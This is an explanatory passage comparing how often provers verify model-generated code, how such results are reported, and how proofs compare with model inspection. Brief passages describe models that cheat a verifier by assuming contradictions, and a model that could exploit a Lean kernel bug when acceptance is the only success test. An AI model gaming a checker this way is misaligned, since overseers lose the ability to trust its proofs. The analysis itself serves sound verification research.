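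Even an exhausted search, which Granberry and colleagues don't call a proof, assumes that the data follows the rules the model inferred. The model inferred them from the database definition and from the forms and other checks in the application. Suppose a web form rejects any discount larger than the subtotal, but an old import script wrote such a discount directly into the database. A stub that followed the form's rule would never return that order, so CrossHair could exhaust the search even though the real function would return a negative balance for it.

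Weak contracts can raise the share too, so some of the 3.6% may be functions whose postconditions say very little.

### Bounded checks on smaller programs

Other experiments with bounded checks report much higher shares. In *SpecPylot*, Ayon and Ahmed (2026) also used CrossHair, but on 20 small Python programs such as an absolute-value function and a binary search. The table compares their results with those of Viverra and BMC-Agent, the two tools for C programs from earlier sections.

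| Source | What the prover checked | Limit | Completed without a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granberry and colleagues | 5,406 functions from web applications | 30 seconds per condition, with a modelled database | About 195 (3.6%) |
| Ayon and Ahmed | 20 small Python programs | CrossHair's time and path limits | 16 (80%) or 15 (75%), depending on the model |
| Wu and colleagues | 514 assertions in 17 generated C programs | Five passes per loop and 60 seconds per solver | 474 (92.2%), plus 5 conditionally |
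| Sun and colleagues | 20 C tasks that the benchmark labels as safe | Unwinding limit of 64 | 18 (90%) |

Ayon and Ahmed count a program as passed only if CrossHair's search was exhaustive within its limits, so their criterion is close to that of the web application experiment. With contracts written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 of the 20 programs passed, compared with 15 for GPT-4o. This difference means little, because even if the programs were a random sample of similar programs, 16 passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of about 58% to 92%.

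All the other programs were inconclusive, mostly because they had loops with many branches. In the inconclusive cases with Claude's contracts, CrossHair confirmed 91 paths on average and left about 11 undecided. A program with even one undecided path doesn't count as proven.

No program ended with a counterexample, but the programs could still be wrong because SpecPylot repairs only the contract. The 80% is how often the model found a contract that the existing code meets.

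For Viverra, the proven share depends on whether one counts assertions or programs. The provers unconditionally verified 92.2% of all assertions, but only 8 of the 17 programs (47%) had every assertion verified this way. A tic-tac-toe program supplied 85 of the 514 assertions, and all 85 were verified. Of the 35 assertions that failed or timed out, 14 came from the base addition program with its false counterexamples. Both percentages apply only to the reduced programs, not to the ones users receive.

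Sun and colleagues' result depends on the choice of tasks. Their 20 safe tasks come from a C library by Amazon Web Services, and for each one the prover had to show that the program can't reach a marked error. A perfect score was possible because all 20 were safe. The same experiment included seven faulty tasks, and BMC-Agent found the fault in each. Including them in the denominator would lower the proven share to 67%, even though the tool's performance would be the same.

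BMC-Agent's language model did not increase the number of proofs, because plain CBMC also proved 18 and left the same two tasks open. When the researchers replaced CBMC with ESBMC, BMC-Agent proved only 13 and raised two false alarms. Changing the prover thus lowered the proven share by 25 percentage points on the same code.

### Unbounded proofs

Sun and colleagues also tested the contracts that BMC-Agent writes for existing programs, using two provers that do not limit the number of loop iterations. Frama-C's prover accepted 209 of 251 C programs (83%), and OpenJML accepted 112 of 120 Java programs (93%).

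The C result is more informative than the Java result, despite the lower percentage. The C benchmark supplied properties that the prover had to prove, so the model couldn't succeed just by writing a weak contract. For the Java programs, OpenJML checked only contracts and loop annotations that the model had written itself.

Models usually succeed less often when they write both the function and the proof for a fixed contract. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 77 textbook algorithms. Experts wrote equivalent contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean, so that differences in success rates between the languages would not come from easier contracts. The models could revise their answers after reading the prover's error messages. In the table below, the first percentage in each cell is the share of tasks for which the prover accepted the answer. The second is the share that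 remained after another model checked that the program used the requested algorithm and didn't cheat.

| Model and number of repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 rounds | 21.0% / 13.5% | 7.7% / 7.0% | 12.6% / 7.0% |

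Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps by itself. In Lean the model has to supply those steps, and in Verus it also has to follow Rust's strict rules about memory. Graph algorithms and advanced data structures were especially hard in Verus and Lean.

If the checking model made no mistakes, Gemini's proven share in Dafny lies between 40.3% and 55.8%. The checking model rejected some programs for cheating, for example by assuming something contradictory, and others for using a simpler algorithm than the task requested. A simpler algorithm can still satisfy the contract, so some of the rejected programs may have valid proofs.

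Language models did better on Vericoding, an earlier collection of 12,504 specifications. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), they solved 82% of its Dafny tasks, 44% of its Verus tasks and 27% of its Lean tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high rates to the large number of simple tasks. They also object that the problems, or the strength of the contracts, often differ between languages. One tool may have to prove only that a program stays within an array's bounds, while another has to prove that the program returns the right answer.

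Code can be correct even when the proven share is low. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, OpenAI's older model o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but completed only 4.9% of the proofs, so most of its unproven programs were correct.

Newer models have done much better on some Lean tasks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a software-verification set. Zhao and colleagues used different tasks, so the two results don't show how much the models have improved.

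### Why the rates differ

CrossHair completed its search for 80% of the small programs but only 3.6% of the functions from web applications. Size is one reason, because every additional branch can double the number of paths. Small programs also rarely call anything outside Python, whereas the functions in web applications constantly use databases and web frameworks. The experiments differed in other ways, such as their time limits, so we can't tell from them how much each cause contributed.

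Task difficulty also affects the share proven in unbounded proofs. The repair system in *AxDafny* proved 75% of its easy programming tasks, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones. Its overall rate was 56.4% on a mix of 100 easy, 100 medium and 50 hard tasks. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 52%. Similarly, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists the original Lean results for three parts of Vericoding. The share of tasks solved by at least one of nine models was 12.9% for arithmetic on very large numbers, 25.4% for Verina and 44.2% for tasks adapted from a collection of Verus programs.

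A weak contract is usually easier to prove. In Viverra's bubble sort program, one assertion is that two swap counters are equal, right after the program copies one to the other. It was meant to represent the claim that the program counts its swaps correctly, but it would hold even if the count were wrong. This assertion counts as much toward the 92.2% as the assertion that the array is sorted. The assertions that timed out tended to be demanding, such as a claim about every row, column and square of a sudoku board.

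Who writes the contract can affect the rate in the same way. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) had models write both the contract and the function in Dafny from an English description. With repeated repairs, the best model, Gemma 4-31B, reached 90.91%, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 81.82%. GPT-OSS-120B reached only 21.0% in Dafny with contracts written by Zhao and colleagues' experts. The problems and the contracts both differed, so who wrote the contracts explains only part of the gap.

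Those two high percentages also show why a report should give counts. The dataset is named NL2VC-60, but neither percentage can be a share of 60 problems, because 54 successes would be 90% and 55 would be 91.67%. The percentages do match 9 and 10 successes out of 11. A reader who assumed 60 problems would be too confident in the result.

Allowing more attempts per task raises the proven share, because a task counts as proven if any attempt succeeds. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the prover accepted 21.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's Dafny answers after one run of 15 repair rounds. With ten runs per task, it accepted at least one answer for 44.2% of the tasks. AxDafny's system also had up to 20 attempts per task, while GPT-5.5 alone had one.

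The way attempts are counted can change which tool looks better. Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent and an older tool, SpecGen, ten times on each of the 120 Java programs, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. SpecGen succeeded at least once on 116 programs and BMC-Agent on 112, but 88.1% of BMC-Agent's individual attempts succeeded, compared with 84.9% of SpecGen's. These results favor SpecGen for someone who can make ten attempts per program and BMC-Agent for someone who wants the first attempt to work.

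The number of tasks solved also depends on the software that runs the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, FORALL-LEAN-AGENT solved 100 tasks using OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 67 using another coding agent, OpenCode. Adding tools for Lean to OpenCode raised its total only to 70.

Two correct functions with the same contract may also differ in how hard they are to prove. *P³* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compares two Lean functions that return the largest number in a list. One calls itself on the rest of the list, and its proof can follow the same steps. The other keeps a running maximum, so its proof first needs a more general statement that covers every starting value. If a model writes the second function without taking the proof into account, it may run out of proof attempts even though the function is correct.

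To avoid this, Li and colleagues had models plan the program and the proof together. Across three benchmarks and four models, this approach solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two other methods. One benchmark, built from 108 open-source libraries, contains 519 theorems. Each library counts as one task, so a library with even one missing proof counts as unsolved. The proven share could be much higher if theorems were counted instead.

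Finally, the rate depends on which axioms a proof may use. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Claude Opus 5 at low effort solved all 100 tasks with FORALL-LEAN-AGENT, but only 89 under a stricter rule about axioms, so a report should list the ones it allowed.

A contract may also leave out something that users need, such as speed. AxDafny translated its proven programs into Python and ran them on the original tests, which have time and memory limits. Of the 127 proven programs for easy and medium tasks, 38 passed and the other 89 used too much time or memory. The proofs remain valid because the contracts didn't mention speed, but only 19% of the 200 tasks ended with a proven program that was fast enough. The translation caused part of the problem, since it makes some operations slower.

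### A short form for reporting a proven share

A report can prevent most of these misunderstandings if it includes the following items. The right-hand column uses the CrossHair experiment as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Contracts in the set, and how people chose them | 5,406 functions from 11 Python web applications, ranked by risk, with one contract each |
| Author of the code | Existing open-source projects |
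| Author of the contracts | Claude Opus 5.5, with no manual edits |
| Prover and limits | CrossHair 0.0.104, with 30 seconds per condition |
| Assumptions | The database follows the rules that the model inferred |
| Attempts per contract | One final check, after up to two automatic repairs at each step |
| Search completed, no counterexample | About 195 (3.6%) |
| Real bug, according to the audit | 241 (4.5%) |
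| Other reported violations | 1,872 (34.6%) |
| Search unfinished | About 2,090 (38.6%) |
| Never checked | 1,012 (18.7%) |

The five outcomes add up to the whole set, so a reader can calculate any other share from them. A tool can produce some of the counts automatically, as Vera's compiler does for proven conditions and runtime checks. The report should also include the results of testing the contracts themselves, such as how many mutants they rejected, because a reader can't identify weak contracts from the outcomes.

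A one-sentence summary of the result should still name the set of contracts, the time limit and the main assumption. For this experiment, it could read, "For about 195 of 5,406 model-written contracts (3.6%), CrossHair completed its search within 30 seconds per condition without finding a violation, assuming that our model of the database is right."

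## What the proofs add when a model wrote the code

A language model that can write a function can also read one and look for bugs, often more cheaply than a prover can. Proofs of generated code therefore have to offer something that inspection by a model doesn't. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. Models produce code faster than people can read it.
2. A contract can be shorter than the code, so a person can read the contract instead.
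3. If a prover accepts the code, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.
4. An attacker can pick a rare input that sampled tests miss, whereas a proof covers rare inputs too.

### Reading the contract instead of the code

The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* describes a Carnegie Mellon study from January 2026, which found that coding models can speed up development but also lower the quality of the code. The faults can be hard to see. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) shows a function completed by GitHub Copilot that was meant to read a user's public encryption key but opens `id_rsa`, which holds the private key. The code runs without an error, and a reader who doesn't know the file names would probably accept it.

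Models can read the code instead of people, but someone then has to check their bug reports. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, no human has looked at most of that model's findings. Of 27 findings, 14 had the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those ratings were too high.

The second step depends on the function. Two conditions describe sorting, however complicated the algorithm is, but the contract for `share` is longer than its body. A contract saves the most effort when one short rule covers a large system. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a blockchain example: every accepted transaction can pay at least its own processing fees when it runs. That rule takes a few seconds to read, but the proof, which was about a model of the system, took four person-weeks in July 2025, when coding agents were much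 less helpful.

A proof only moves the trust from the code to the contract. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz points out that somebody has to define how an application should behave before a model can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything. But a short contract is easier to examine than long code, and its author can test it against wrong outputs. This advantage is lost if nobody reads the contract, or if the contract is as long and intricate as the function.

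### Viverra's user study

People who do read the code might still benefit from proven facts beside it. Wu and colleagues tested this with programs that Viverra had generated and annotated. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, each about one assertion that the provers had verified without conditions. One question was about the order in which a program prints the points of a connected group in a network.

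The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had to work in information technology and have at least 1,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate above 95%. Each task had one C program and one question, a three-minute limit and a payment of $0.50. For every question, one group saw the plain program and another saw it with the facts as comments. At least 20 people answered each version, giving 400 completions in total. Nobody answered both versions of the same question, but one person could answer several questions, so there may have been fewer than 400 participants.

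With the comments, accuracy was higher on eight questions and the same on the other two. If the comments made no difference, the chance of all eight differences going the same way would be under 1%. On the question about the network, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%, although people with the comments took 96 seconds instead of 82. Overall, people answered faster with the comments, and among those who answered correctly, the group with comments was faster on six of the ten questions.

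The study supports proofs less strongly than these numbers suggest. Every question came from a verified assertion, and the comments restated those assertions in plain English, so participants could answer by finding the right comment. Unverified comments from the model might have helped just as much, but no group saw any. Participants also didn't have to find a bug or decide whether to accept a program.

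Wu and colleagues recommend a larger study with professional developers. They also warn that partial specifications may lead users to believe the whole program is correct. A study could test this by planting a bug that the proven facts don't cover and measuring whether the comments make people more likely to overlook it.

### What else a proof relies on

The third step is most convincing when a proof is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The checker's verdict comes from its kernel, a small program that checks every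 step against the rules of logic, regardless of how Claude found the steps.

Provers built on SMT solvers, such as Dafny and Kani, usually don't have such a kernel, so their users rely on the whole solver and on the program that translates the code into a formula.

Even a kernel can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any theorem follows. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

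The software around the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as checked. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up strings, but the kernel's logic was sound.

A second, independently written checker helps because it is unlikely to contain the same bug, though it is less effective against somebody who attacks both checkers. An external checker called nanoda did not have the July bug, according to the Lean (2026) release notes. But Kumar demonstrated that a proof could exploit that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time.

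A proof about a sorting function is unlikely to trigger a bug by accident that makes the checker accept an invalid proof. The risk is higher if a model tries thousands of proofs and acceptance is the only test of success, because a proof that exploits the bug passes that test just as a valid one does.

The program that finally runs also includes parts that the proof usually takes for granted:

- **The compiler.** Anthropic's researchers found that the Rust compiler could accept code written entirely in safe Rust that read memory after the program had released it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). A proof about Rust source code normally assumes that this can't happen.
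- **The runtime.** *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.
- **The environment model.** CrossHair's results for web applications depend on the database stubs, which can hide a bug if they leave out a row that the real database contains.

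People can reduce these risks without removing them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points to CompCert, an optimizing C compiler that comes with a proof in Rocq. Testing the finished program can also expose faults in these parts.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Sampled tests give evidence about inputs like the ones tested, but an attacker can send something else. One bug CrossHair found was in the chat program Zulip, which sets no limit on the length of a new password. Zulip passes the password to a library that stops with an error if it is longer than 100 characters. CrossHair constructed a 108-character password that makes the server fail. A test generator that stops at 50 characters would never find this bug, no matter how many tests it ran.

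Language models also make the attacker's search easier. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that could let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Decades of tests and human review had missed the flaw, which supports the fourth step. But a model found it, so a proof isn't the only way to find inputs that trigger such flaws.

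A bounded proof doesn't cover inputs beyond its bound. If a prover has checked `count_positive` on arrays of up to 255 elements, an attacker can send 256 positive numbers. An attacker can also send input that violates a precondition. A function that receives data from outside therefore needs either a precondition that holds for everything that can arrive, or a check before the call that rejects any input that violates the precondition. The packet parser from the BMC-Agent example rejects short packets before it reads the first number.

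### Inspection by the same model

In a comparison by Granberry and colleagues, inspection found more bugs than the CrossHair pipeline. Both methods used Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 1,429 files from the 11 web applications. For the inspection, four agents read each file, looking for logic errors, edge cases, damaged data and poor error handling. A sceptical agent then filtered their reports. A bug counted only if a test reproduced it in the unmodified code.

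| | Inspection | CrossHair pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced bugs | 1,824 | 1,050 |
| Bugs that the other method missed | 1,086 | 312 |
| Tests showing a wrong output | 57% | 30% |
| Tests showing a crash | 29% | 56% |
| Judged real in a blind review | 70% of 50 | 72% of 50 |

CrossHair found 221 of the pipeline's 1,050 bugs. The model found the other 829 while writing contracts, so working out what a function should do is evidently a good way to find bugs, even before a solver runs. The count of 221 is lower than the 241 refuted functions that the audit attributed to real bugs because it includes each bug once, at the function that contains it, and only if a test reproduces it.

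CrossHair found 73 of the 312 bugs that inspection missed, so running both methods would find 17% more bugs than inspection alone. The strictest measure of the solver's contribution is the 45 bugs that neither inspection nor contract writing had flagged. Of these, 37 could be triggered through a public entry point of the running application, and the audit rated eight as medium and one as high in severity.

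Almost all of the 45 involved an input that passes every check before the failing line. One program crashes when a specification contains an empty list, as in `{"max": []}`, and another fails on the malformed web address `//[`. The Zulip password is another example. A person or a model reading the function can easily assume that such inputs are harmless or can't occur.

Inspection was better at finding code that runs normally but returns the wrong answer. A solver can find such bugs only if a postcondition excludes the wrong answer. In one customer-management program, the contract required the exchange rate of the state currency to be 1. The code set a neighbouring yes-or-no field to 1 instead, and CrossHair returned a counterexample.

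In the blind review, one of the researchers judged 100 bugs without knowing which method had found them. The reviewer accepted similar percentages from both methods, which suggests that neither produced many more false alarms than the other. Of the pipeline's 50 bugs, the reviewer rated 31 as crashes. Inspection's bugs included 12 crashes, and their most common rating was "minor". The reviewer accepted 82% of the bugs that an end-to-end test had reproduced, but just 4 of the 18 reproduced only by a direct call to the function.

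The pipeline was also more expensive than inspection. Its model calls cost at least $2,821, or about $2.69 per reproduced bug. Inspection cost about $712, plus $925 to reproduce the bugs in 1,126 functions. The pipeline's tests had already covered the other 738 functions. If reproducing the bugs in those had cost the same on average, inspection would have cost about $1.23 per bug. Adding the pipeline after inspection would cost at least $9 for each of the 312 additional bugs. These figures exclude the time people spend fixing the bugs.

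The comparison has weaknesses that could favor either method. Where both methods reported a bug in the same function, Granberry and colleagues credited inspection without checking that it was the same bug. They tested one model and did not measure how much the results vary between runs. No maintainer reviewed the reports, although maintainers had independently fixed 22 of 45 high-ranked bugs by the time the researchers checked.

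An experiment at Anthropic also favoured reading over symbolic execution. Help Net Security reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four libraries with 21 known bugs. In one round, the model saw only the code, and in the other it also received the invariant (the rule the code should follow) that the bug violated.

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found with the invariant |
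|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by a model | 0 | 13, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

In an informal correctness proof, the model reasons about why the code is correct, but no proof checker examines the argument. This method found 8 of the 21 bugs without the invariant and all 21 with it, so most of the difficulty was working out what the code should do. That is a good reason to write contracts even without a prover. However, the researchers already knew which rule each bug violated, and someone writing a contract in advance might leave that rule out.

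The models' memory of known bugs may have inflated the results. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recognized by any model, and Claude Mythos 5.2, the best model at reviewing code, found five of those nine.

Fuzzing can be more effective than this. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, in which a model writes invariants and a fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to violating them. CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other agent systems on two collections of known flaws. An invariant may therefore be more useful to a fuzzer that can measure how close an input comes to violating it.

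The model under test did not write the web applications or the four libraries for these experiments. A model that inspects its own code might repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug, and these comparisons can't measure how often that happens.

### Properties that the contract leaves out

A prover checks only what somebody has stated. For example, a function might compare a password with the correct one, character by character, and stop at the first difference. Its postcondition is that the result is true exactly when the two are equal. The function satisfies this for every input, but it takes slightly longer when more of the first characters are right. An attacker who can measure the timing can guess one character at a time. For eight lowercase letters, that takes at most 8 · 26 = 208 guesses instead of 26⁸, about 209 billion.

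A programmer can add a counter for the comparisons and require it to equal the password's length. A proof then rules out stopping early, but the compiler or processor may still introduce timing differences.

Leaked data needs a different kind of condition, because it involves two runs. Let f(x, s) be everything an outsider can observe when the public input is x and the secret is s. The function leaks nothing about the secret if

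f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for all x, s₁ and s₂.

An ordinary postcondition describes one run of a function, but checking that the output doesn't depend on a secret means comparing two runs. A prover can do this by analyzing two copies of the function together, with the same public input and different secrets. Somebody still has to think of the requirement, and many programs have to reveal a little about their secrets. A login page, for instance, has to show whether the password was right.

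### Code that arrives with its proof

Some safety rules apply to many functions, so nobody should have to write them again for each one. Kamran and colleagues built a proposal on this idea, which they call proof-carrying code completions. Whoever supplies the model also supplies a proof with each piece of code, and the user's computer checks it. The process has four steps:

1. The user picks a safety property from a list, such as that no file path may contain `..`, and can reuse it for every later request.
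2. The system translates the property into preconditions on all the functions that can open, read or write files. Generated code may reach files only through these functions.
3. The model writes the code in Dafny, including whatever the prover needs to show that each call meets the preconditions.
4. Dafny checks the result. If the check fails, the error messages go back to the model, for up to five attempts.

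The user doesn't have to trust the model or the company that runs it. If the company changed the code before delivering it, the changed version would have to pass the same check.

The researchers tried this on one task, in which GPT-4 had to add a file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. An ordinary Python version accepted the name `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder to a sensitive system file. With the safety property, GPT-4 produced a Dafny version that passed on the first attempt, for about 11 cents.

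GPT-4 met the requirement by adding preconditions to its own function, so the proof shows that the function is safe if its caller has already rejected names like `../../etc/passwd`. If the name comes from a web form, the code behind the form needs that check. Useless code, such as a function that never touches a file, would also satisfy the safety property. Kamran and colleagues read the output to confirm that it did the task, and they wrote the preconditions on the file functions by hand.

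### When the code or the prover changes

A proof can fail after a prover upgrade even if nobody has changed the code. Provers use heuristics to search for proofs, so a new version may not find a proof that an older version found. The function is still correct, but its owner can no longer confirm that with the current tool.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes using a coding agent to repair old proofs. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved memory operations in SPARK, a version of Ada for formal proof, but the current prover no longer accepted them. He estimated that repairing the proofs himself would take several days. He gave the agent the code, his original blog post about the proofs, and a few general hints, and it finished in about an hour.

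He then asked it to make the proofs easier to find. The time limit dropped from 600 seconds to 120, and the prover's effort setting from level 4 to level 2.

Ochem is the chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and this is a single success that he chose to publish. The task also suited an agent unusually well, because the code was already correct, the contracts existed, and old assertions recorded much of the reasoning. Code that changes every week is harder, because a failed proof may mean a new bug, an outdated contract or only a missing hint for the prover. As in any automatic repair, the contract has to stay fixed while the agent works.

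### Models that write unbounded proofs

Cost used to be the main objection to unbounded proofs. Tweag (2026) notes that most software projects decided, rightly or wrongly, that they couldn't recover the expense, and that many people now hope models will make such proofs much cheaper.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem tested this hope on existing libraries. Granberry and colleagues cite this project, which has 239 proven entry points in 123 libraries. According to the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. It then wrote proofs that the entry points don't crash under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof.

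One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Another, an out-of-range read, depends on the order in which a program uses its files. Ordinary fuzzing had missed bugs like these for years.

Because the proofs are about compiled machine code, they don't rely on the compiler being correct. They do rely on a model of Linux, and they cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, one family of processors. They also show only that the library never crashes, so it could still return the wrong answer.

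Metz reports that several companies have more ambitious plans to verify software in Lean, including the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. They hope models will do in hours or days what takes experts years. Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, but the investment does not show that the method works on ordinary applications. Experts cited by The Indian Express say it is much less clear what counts as correct for something like a social media service than in mathematics.

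Results are better when experts have already shown that the contracts can be proved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% of 849 tasks, which Yang and colleagues explain came from eight Rust systems that developers had already verified.

### Choosing a check for a given function

Inspection is a sensible first check for almost every generated function because it takes little effort, needs no contract and found the most bugs in both comparisons. Whether to add another check depends mainly on who supplies the inputs, how serious a failure would be and whether anyone can write a short contract.

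| Check | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | Mistakes are cheap to correct, or the requirements are too vague for a contract | The layout of an internal report |
| Tests from a contract | The contract can run, but the code depends on databases or operations that defeat the solver | Most functions of a web application |
| Bounded proof | A rare input could do harm, and the program enforces a size limit that the prover can reach | A parser for packets of limited length |
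| Unbounded proof | Inputs have no practical size limit, a failure would be expensive, and the contract will rarely change | A decompression library that many programs use |

A rough estimate can help with expensive checks. Let p be the chance that a bug remains after inspection, d the chance that the proof attempt would expose it, and L the loss if it stays. The attempt is worth its cost C if

p · d · L > C.

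In the CrossHair experiment, the search cost $9 or more per additional bug. That is cheap for a payment service but may not be for a small internal tool, because somebody has to deal with every report and the audit rated 689 of the pipeline's 1,050 bugs as low in severity.

Functions without loops are worth trying to prove more often than the table indicates, because their proofs need no bound. For `count_positive`, the choice between a bounded and an unbounded proof depends on whether the program rejects arrays of more than 255 elements. If it does, a bounded proof up to that size covers every input the function can receive. If it doesn't, trying to prove the function without a bound would fail and lead the programmer to the bug.
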